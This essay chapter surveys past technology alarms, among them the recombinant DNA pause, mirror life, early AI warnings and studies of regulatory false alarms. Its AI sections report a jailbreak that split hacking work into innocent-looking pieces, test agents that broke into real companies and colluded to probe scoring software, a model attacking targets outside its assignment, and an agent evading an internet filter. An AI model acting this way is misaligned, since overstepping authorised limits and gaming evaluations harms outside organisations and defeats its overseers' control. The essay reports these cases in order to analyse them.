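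Manufacturers who grew polio vaccine in monkey cells had already accidentally given several million people the virus SV40. Experts who met in January 1973 found no sign that these people had more cancer than anyone else, though a fuller search was still needed. This was reassuring about the virus, but it couldn't show what would happen if gut bacteria started carrying its genes.

In a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

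- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have;
- joining the DNA of tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

The signers asked researchers only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay or even prevent some worthwhile research. One of the eleven was James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick.

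Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the request to one in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the pause on recombinant DNA work. The signers were asking for limits on their own field, so it is hard to accuse them of exaggerating the danger for profit.

### Asilomar and the rules

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Watson had already changed his mind. On the second day he called for the research to resume without the detailed restrictions that one of the working groups had proposed. According to Fredrickson, the biochemist Maxine Singer immediately asked Watson what had changed in the past six months.

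Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, argued for making the research safer by using strains of bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, in addition to keeping them behind filters and airlocks. Freitas and Merkle's proposal for nanomachines that need an ingredient not found in nature relies on the same principle. On the third evening, a group of lawyers described what might happen to a scientist whose experiment made someone ill, which made the audience more eager to agree on rules of their own. When Berg called the final vote, only four or five people, including Watson, voted against.

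The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out the agreement that most work could go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The precautions would be strictest at the start, and scientists would change them as they learned more. A few experiments remained off limits, including those using DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins. The organisers acknowledged that many of the hazards might be smaller or less likely than they suspected.

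Some people thought the participants had the wrong expertise. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with the germs that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". By contrast, Science for the People, a group that included several molecular biologists, thought scientists could not be trusted to regulate themselves and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say.

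NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in July 1976. As the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains, each type of experiment had a physical and a biological containment level. The physical levels ran from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out), and the biological levels from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required a weakened form of K-12 of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture can contain a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a spill of that size. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

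Even with the guidelines in place, some Harvard biologists objected when the university wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held crowded public hearings, and in the summer of 1976 the city council asked for a halt to all P3 and P4 work with recombinant DNA. A board of local residents, most with no background in biology, spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research proceed with a few safeguards beyond those of NIH, and the council made this law the following month. (The National Library of Medicine is wrong that no local controls became law.) The residents had reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar.

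### Testing the danger

The experiments that the scientists at Asilomar considered too risky were often the ones that would have shown how large the risk was. They therefore tested parts of the feared chain of events separately. For a disaster to happen, laboratory bacteria would have to survive in people, the new genes would have to make them harmful or spread to other bacteria, and the harm would have to pass from person to person.

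Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, tested the first part by giving K-12 to human volunteers. Both men measured how long it survived in the gut, and Anderson also checked whether it passed a plasmid to other bacteria there. K-12 survived poorly, and the two men told the Asilomar conference that such a transfer was unlikely.

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could be turned into a germ that causes epidemics, and concluded that this was not a serious hazard. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to attach to the gut, resist the body's defences, do damage and reach new people, and a stray piece of foreign DNA is very unlikely to provide all these abilities. Fredrickson notes that one of the Asilomar working groups had already made similar calculations, but the conference moved too fast for people to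 absorb them.

The most direct test used a tumour virus. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH led a team that put the complete DNA of polyoma, which causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. They chose polyoma because mice catch it so easily that even a small amount of escaping virus should have shown up. A man who lived near the laboratory sued to stop the experiment, but a federal judge refused in 1978. The researchers then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none of the mice caught the virus. When the researchers cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid and injected it by itself, it did infect mice, so the DNA still worked, but the bacteria were not delivering it in a form that could cause an infection.

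The results covered only one virus in one kind of bacterium, so they could not prove that every combination was safe. But polyoma was close to a worst case and very similar to the virus that had worried Pollack. The results came out in March 1979. NIH had already relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, relying more on the Falmouth conclusions, and the polyoma results helped justify relaxing them further.

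### Was the pause a mistake?

In articles from the late 1970s, Watson argued that the danger was imaginary and that he should never have signed the letter. He was especially annoyed that the rules held up work on tumour viruses, delaying research on a disease that was killing people to avoid one that nobody had ever seen. He had been more cautious at the 1973 meeting on tumour viruses. When another scientist there suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss if cancer could be controlled, Watson replied that he could not accept them so easily.

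Berg and Singer (1995) concede in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the people who saw no risk were right. By then scientists had carried out millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

We can't tell from that figure alone whether the alarm was false or the precautions averted harm, because researchers did many of the early experiments behind airlocks, with weakened bacteria. The later experiments are more informative because by 1995 most work with recombinant DNA was unregulated, and some high school students were doing it in class. If the precautions had been preventing an epidemic, it should have arrived after people abandoned them. As with cosmic rays, there is also evidence from nature. Berg and Singer point out that genes move between species without scientists' help, and bacteria in the gut have had countless chances to pick up DNA from dead human cells.

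The safety record only puts an upper limit on the risk, so we also need the reasons for thinking that ordinary recombinant bacteria can't start an epidemic. A million experiments without an accident suggest that the chance of an accident in any one experiment is below about 3 in a million. Kent would object that this isn't low enough if an accident could kill a large part of humanity and scientists do millions of experiments.

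This reasoning doesn't cover every experiment that worried Berg and his colleagues. Making a dangerous germ resistant to the drugs used against it could do harm, and NIH still has special rules for such work. Precautions may well be why that work hasn't led to disaster. But the alarm was false for the ordinary gene transfers that make up most of the field.

Even a false alarm can justify a short delay if the delay is cheap and nobody yet knows that the alarm is false. The cost here depends on whether we count only the pause or also the strict rules that followed:

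| Period | What was in force | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1974 to February 1975 | Voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment | 7 months |
| February 1975 to July 1976 | Asilomar agreement as interim rules | 17 months |
| July 1976 to the end of 1978 | NIH guidelines in their strict form | About 2½ years |

The pause was short and did not affect most of biology. The later rules were more of a burden, because few universities had P3 or P4 laboratories and EK2 bacteria were not available until 1976. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to find a secure enough laboratory. But a rival group working with the company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria that year, using synthetic DNA that the strictest rules did not cover. Berg and Singer write that useful products took longer than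 expected partly because the experiments turned out to be hard, so the rules can't explain all of the delay.

The seven-month pause deserves less credit than its defenders give it for the knowledge that later allowed scientists to relax, since the Falmouth meeting and the mouse experiment came years afterward. The mouse experiment had to wait for a secure laboratory and a weakened strain. The pause did provide time to agree on rules that could be loosened without a new law. Berg and Singer think this, together with the public debate, is why Congress never passed restrictive legislation. But Congress might not have considered such legislation if the scientists had kept quiet.

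Fredrickson warns against judging the decisions of 1975 by what we know now, including that none of the hazards appeared. Judged by what people knew at the time, the pause looks reasonable. The slow relaxation of the rules looks less so, because the Falmouth specialists had dismissed the main hazard about eighteen months before NIH substantially eased them. According to Distillations, Berg told an interviewer in March 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would say "if I had to do it over again".

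### Mirror life

Biologists have recently asked each other to stop work on mirror bacteria, at a much earlier stage of research. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, but some researchers had begun working towards it, out of curiosity and because it might have uses.

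In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* called *Confronting risks of mirror life*, along with a 299-page technical report. Living things recognise each other by the shapes of molecules, so the scientists warned that viruses that kill ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect a mirror bacterium, and predators might be unable to digest it. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to detect it, and most antibiotics would probably have little effect. The bacterium could not use many ordinary nutrients, but if it found enough to eat, it might spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species.

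The scenario resembles grey goo, but Smalley's objections are weaker here because a mirror bacterium, unlike Drexler's assembler, would work by chemistry that we know can support life. It would have to compete with ordinary bacteria for food, but it might escape most of the enemies that keep them in check.

Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror organisms. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had worked towards a mirror cell, now fears it could cause irreversible ecological damage and loss of life. IFLScience quotes the group as saying that they were "initially skeptical" of the danger. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

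They also thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Landau-Taylor's complaint about rushed predictions therefore doesn't apply to them.

*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by academics at the National University of Singapore, suggests there may be less time than that. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling "SpudCell", a synthetic cell that could copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was made of ordinary molecules and wasn't fully alive, but it showed progress in combining the parts of a cell. The academics also cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who argued in January that an AI model more powerful than any at the time could considerably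 shorten the work of making a mirror bacterium.

Official bodies have mostly sided with the 38. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee wants a worldwide moratorium. In July the US government said it would not fund any attempt to make mirror organisms. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office, puts such attempts in the same category as experiments that make germs more harmful. Scientists and policy experts discussed the subject again in Singapore at the end of September.

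Building a mirror bacterium remains legal in some places. The American policy is due to take effect in mid-November (Infection Control Today, 2026), and it is not a general ban on privately funded work, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance. A company or a rich individual could still pay for the research in many places. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it would be a very bad idea, so few people may want to try.

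Much of the remaining disagreement among scientists is about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror cell. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system mostly doesn't react to them. More than 20 approved drugs contain at least one right-handed amino acid. But the techniques that produce larger mirror molecules also bring a mirror cell closer. The Singapore academics suggest increasing scrutiny in stages as research begins to combine the abilities needed for a mirror cell. Banning the organism itself would sacrifice little by comparison, since hardly anyone has proposed a use for it that mirror molecules couldn't serve.

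Another objection is that the danger of mirror bacteria is an extrapolation. British government science advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure that hides a bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language kz24.news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. A mirror bacterium might also starve, or lose out to ordinary bacteria that can use far more of the available food. Researchers can test some of this safely, such as how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but they could not be sure how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in soil or in an animal without making one.

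The gradual approach of the 1970s would therefore be much harder to repeat. Berg's colleagues could begin with a weakened strain of a familiar bacterium and relax the rules as results came in. The decisive experiment on mirror life would require the organism that the 38 scientists want nobody to build. Whether their alarm is justified remains unknown, and it could remain unknown indefinitely if everyone follows their advice.

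## Earlier alarms about AI and how they turned out

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, but companies have kept releasing AI systems despite the warnings, so we can compare some of those warnings with what happened. Warnings about hacking and about AI systems that go beyond their instructions have partly come true. Sceptics think the comparison favours them because OpenAI once held back a text generator that now looks primitive, thousands of people signed a letter asking for a pause that never happened, and AI fakes did not wreck the 2024 elections. The first two of these warnings were milder than people remember.

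### GPT-2

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 writes text by predicting one word after another, having learned from 8 million web pages. Its better samples stayed coherent for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the laboratory would publish only a much smaller version. OpenAI was worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

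OpenAI gave no probability or date for any of this. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, so it mainly hoped to give people time to discuss the problem.

The next day, The Independent ran the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), but OpenAI had not made that claim. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had not known the model to be dangerous but weren't sure it was safe, and that they were more concerned about text generators in general. The Next Web also blamed OpenAI for the confusion, because its email to journalists had mixed news about one model with a discussion of the ethics of releasing such models. LeCun jokingly asked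 whether people should stop making babies, since every new human could spread fake news too.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. Its partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their number is a rough measure of its size.)

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
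| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Researchers on extremism at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

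The staged release of GPT-2 probably did not avert a disaster. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-size copy in August 2019, so anyone could get such a model during the last few months of the staged release. Any fear that GPT-2 itself would do serious damage was a false alarm.

OpenAI's actual warning was mostly about later models. It expected misuse to become more likely as the models' text became more reliable and coherent, and this has happened. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert propaganda operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write posts and comments. None seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result.

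### The letter asking for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

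The letter contains no forecast with a date. It says that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that nobody could reliably control the most powerful ones. It asks whether we should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all jobs, or eventually replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of civilisation. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) says the organisers assumed that human-level AI was possible and would come sooner than many people had expected, but that they might be wrong. It cites the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent.

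A headline in Computing called it the "AI doom" letter. The letter does mention losing control of civilisation, but "doom" is a poor description of why people signed. Two MIT students wrote to 143 of the early signatories and heard from 37 (Struckman and Kupiec 2023, *Why They're Worried*). Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario. They mostly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The survey was coursework with a small, self-selected sample, but it is enough to show that we can't treat all 30,000 signatures as predictions of doom.

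There was no general pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and in July Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law as progress. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the same press release that there had been "a lot of talk" but no new laws.

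The letter didn't predict a catastrophe, so sceptics can't count it as a failed prediction of one. They have a better case against signatories who went further, such as James Koppel, who told Struckman and Kupiec that systems more powerful than GPT-4 were not safe to develop at all. Companies have since built many of them without causing a catastrophe, which is evidence against a high risk from each new model. But Koppel also argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be too much, and a few years without disaster can't rule out a risk that small.

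The letter's critics made predictions too. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and relied on exam results, which are poor evidence of usefulness in real work. That objection is much weaker now that AI systems can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person many hours. They also doubted that AI would cause a flood of effective propaganda, because writing false stories is easier than getting people to read them. The 2024 elections were a good test of that prediction.

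### Fakes and the 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many people expected trouble from deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI). Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review of the evidence, quotes another warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

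These warnings at least had a deadline, but few specified how large the effect would be. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024) that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely" affect the American election, but that nobody knew by how much. Such a forecast is almost impossible to refute, because a single misled voter would make it true.

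The fake that attracted the most attention was a January 2024 robocall in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. It reached up to 20,000 voters. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. PolitiFact noted that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

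After most of the year's elections, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's worldwide database. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reported that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice openly used a synthetic copy of it to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. People were also still using cruder tricks, such as slowing down a video of Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk. In one collection of falsehoods about the American election, such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated material.

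Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own forecast, but others found much the same thing. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results, according to Tech Policy Press. Research on persuasion helps explain this. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. If changing minds is this hard for professional campaigns with billions of dollars, it will usually be harder for a stranger with a fake video.

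Data on AI in elections are still poor. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) describe how their team at New York University tried to build a full archive of AI in American political communication and found only 71 examples. Meta and Google label some adverts as digitally created but leave the label out of the data that researchers can search, so the team had to look through the adverts one by one. The researchers agree that the worst predictions failed, but think it is too early to say that AI had little effect. Their caution makes sense for local races, where a fake could go unnoticed by anyone who keeps a database. It is a weaker defence of the comparison with an atomic bomb, because someone should have noticed an effect that large.

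Precautions probably don't explain the outcome. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many questions about the American election, but anyone could still make a cheap fake, and those didn't cause a disaster either. The prediction that AI fakes would swing national elections in 2024 therefore looks like a false alarm.

That doesn't settle what later systems could do. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI system that can hold a persuasive conversation is a different threat from a fake photograph. But its user would still have to get voters to talk to it, so Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about reaching an audience matters here too.

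### Helping beginners with biology

A more serious fear is that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. In July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI would be able to fill in the steps such people were missing. He thought this would allow many more of them to carry out large-scale attacks.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group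 (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. So few people in either group finished that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

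Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and it concerns well-funded experts rather than beginners. No known attack has borne out Amodei's warning, but the trial took place at the start of his two-to-three-year window, so it can't refute the warning either.

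### Espionage with an AI doing most of the work

The record on hacking gives sceptics less reassurance. In 2018 Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would let attackers carry out many labour-intensive cyberattacks at once. They considered technology that was plausible within about five years.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected in September and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude, Anthropic's model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They split the work into innocent-looking pieces and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90%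 of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Even so, if the account is broadly right, this was the kind of harm the 2018 warning described, though the damage was modest. The warning was about people misusing AI, and the hackers remained in charge throughout.

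### AI agents that attacked real systems

Yudkowsky and many others who warn about AI are more worried about systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. One early and fairly precise version of this concern is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.

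A related incident happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and to attack only the targets in the test. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

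METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The incident confirms several earlier warnings. AI agents took unauthorised actions in pursuit of something connected with their score, and they got into a real company's systems. They also worked together despite safeguards meant to keep them apart, and the people running the test did not identify them as the attackers until a week after the attack ended.

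The incident does not confirm that AI can escape human control on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they were doing. METR's findings also don't suggest that the agents were trying to gain power or avoid being shut down, as the AI does in Yudkowsky's scenario. An agent that breaks into a company to learn about a test has a narrow goal, and its success is weak evidence that it could resist a determined effort to stop it.

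A sceptic could go further and call the attack an ordinary security failure, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack and then failed to confine them. Some other incidents fit this description well. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

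But better confinement would not remove the tendency to exceed instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No real system was at risk, and the public version of Astra has its filters on. Still, the more capable model exceeded its assignment more often, the opposite of what we would expect if better models simply understood their instructions better.

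The incidents continued after the August reports. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The company stopped that run, and within days it said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If OpenAI had only wanted to advertise the power of its products, it could have done so without pausing work or shelving a release.

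## How often such alarms have been false

The alarms over grey goo, particle colliders and gene splicing all ended without the feared disaster, while some warnings about AI have partly come true. Counting these cases would not give a useful base rate, because they are the famous ones, and alarms often become famous by being vivid or wrong. A useful base rate requires collecting many alarms and checking each one. Researchers have mostly done this for health and the environment, where there are enough cases to count.

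### The search for false positives

Critics of regulation complain that governments restrict harmless things out of fear. In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published a book about the opposite mistake, ignoring early warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Two researchers searched for such examples for the second volume, published in 2013.

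Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, defined a "regulatory false positive" as a case in which regulators acted to reduce a suspected risk from an activity, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. A ban, a restriction or a warning label counts as action, but a decision to do more research does not.

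They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. For each case they looked for a verdict from an international body such as the World Health Organization, then from national agencies, and then from research papers. The results first appeared in a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The 2013 list divides up like this:

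| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

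Only 4 of the 88 cases, or 4.5%, met the definition of a false alarm. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning in the United States because it gave rats bladder cancer, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't matter in people. American regulators held back food irradiation, which kills germs, long after there was good evidence that irradiated food was safe to eat. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to ruin much of the harvest, but the disease did far less damage than it had the year before.

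The fourth case did the most harm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus came back, but the committee never properly discussed this. The flu did not return that winter, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time health officials stopped the programme in December. They stopped it because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Officials had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

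Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible, given what people knew about flu at the time. But the case shows that precautions can also kill people. Neither this alarm nor the one over the maize disease was about a technology, which leaves only two false positives that were.

### Why 4 in 88 is not the base rate

Hansen and Tickner sampled only alarms that critics had already called false. They credit 28 of the 88 alarms to a single work, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Dangers that no critic disputes are missing from the list, which makes false alarms look more common than they are.

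The definition can also undercount false alarms, because it excludes any that regulators ignored. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, but it isn't a false positive here because no government banned the vaccine. We can't count all 11 unregulated alarms as false, though, because one of them was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

A case also qualified more easily as a real risk, which required a hazard and some exposure to it, than as a false positive, which required high confidence that there was no harm. Such confidence is very hard to get. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category of things that probably don't cause cancer in humans. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the first version of the study labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody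 had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin was real.

Some of the verdicts look odd. The cases classed as real risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration considers safe. But the unsettled cases include the human form of mad cow disease, which has killed more than 170 people in Britain, so the mistakes don't all make the case for precaution look stronger. A real risk can also be much smaller than the warnings suggested. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir high in the mountains of the eastern United States, but most American forests showed no known harm.

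Hansen and Tickner favour precaution and conclude that the fear of false positives is "misplaced". They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, which could change the result greatly. If all 32 unsettled risks and all 11 unregulated alarms turned out to be false, the total would be 47 of 88, or 53%. The false-alarm rate on this list could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 53%, and the list may not be a fair sample.

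The review is better evidence about the critics than about how often alarms are false. Critics who listed groundless fears included the hole in the ozone layer, second-hand smoke and asbestos in schools, so such lists are worth checking before using them in an argument about AI.

### Other lists, other rates

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the Syracuse University sociologist Mazur started from the observation that scientists usually agree in the end about whether an alleged hazard is real. They now agree that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges and spray cans, destroy ozone, while research has not supported the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia. Mazur used a list that Edward Lawless had drawn up in the 1970s. Lawless had found more than 200 episodes in which news about a technology alarmed people, and he chose 45 for close study without following strict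 criteria. Mazur took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and judged them with about 30 years of hindsight.

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings were valid and 13 were not. This is a fairer sample than the list of 88, because Lawless did not choose the cases for having turned out to be false. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more likely to be true than those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings pushed hard in the press were true about as often as the rest.

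Hindsight doesn't always settle whether an alarm was false, however. Hansen and Tickner took the case of mercury in fish from Mazur's book as an alleged false alarm, but decided that the risk was real.

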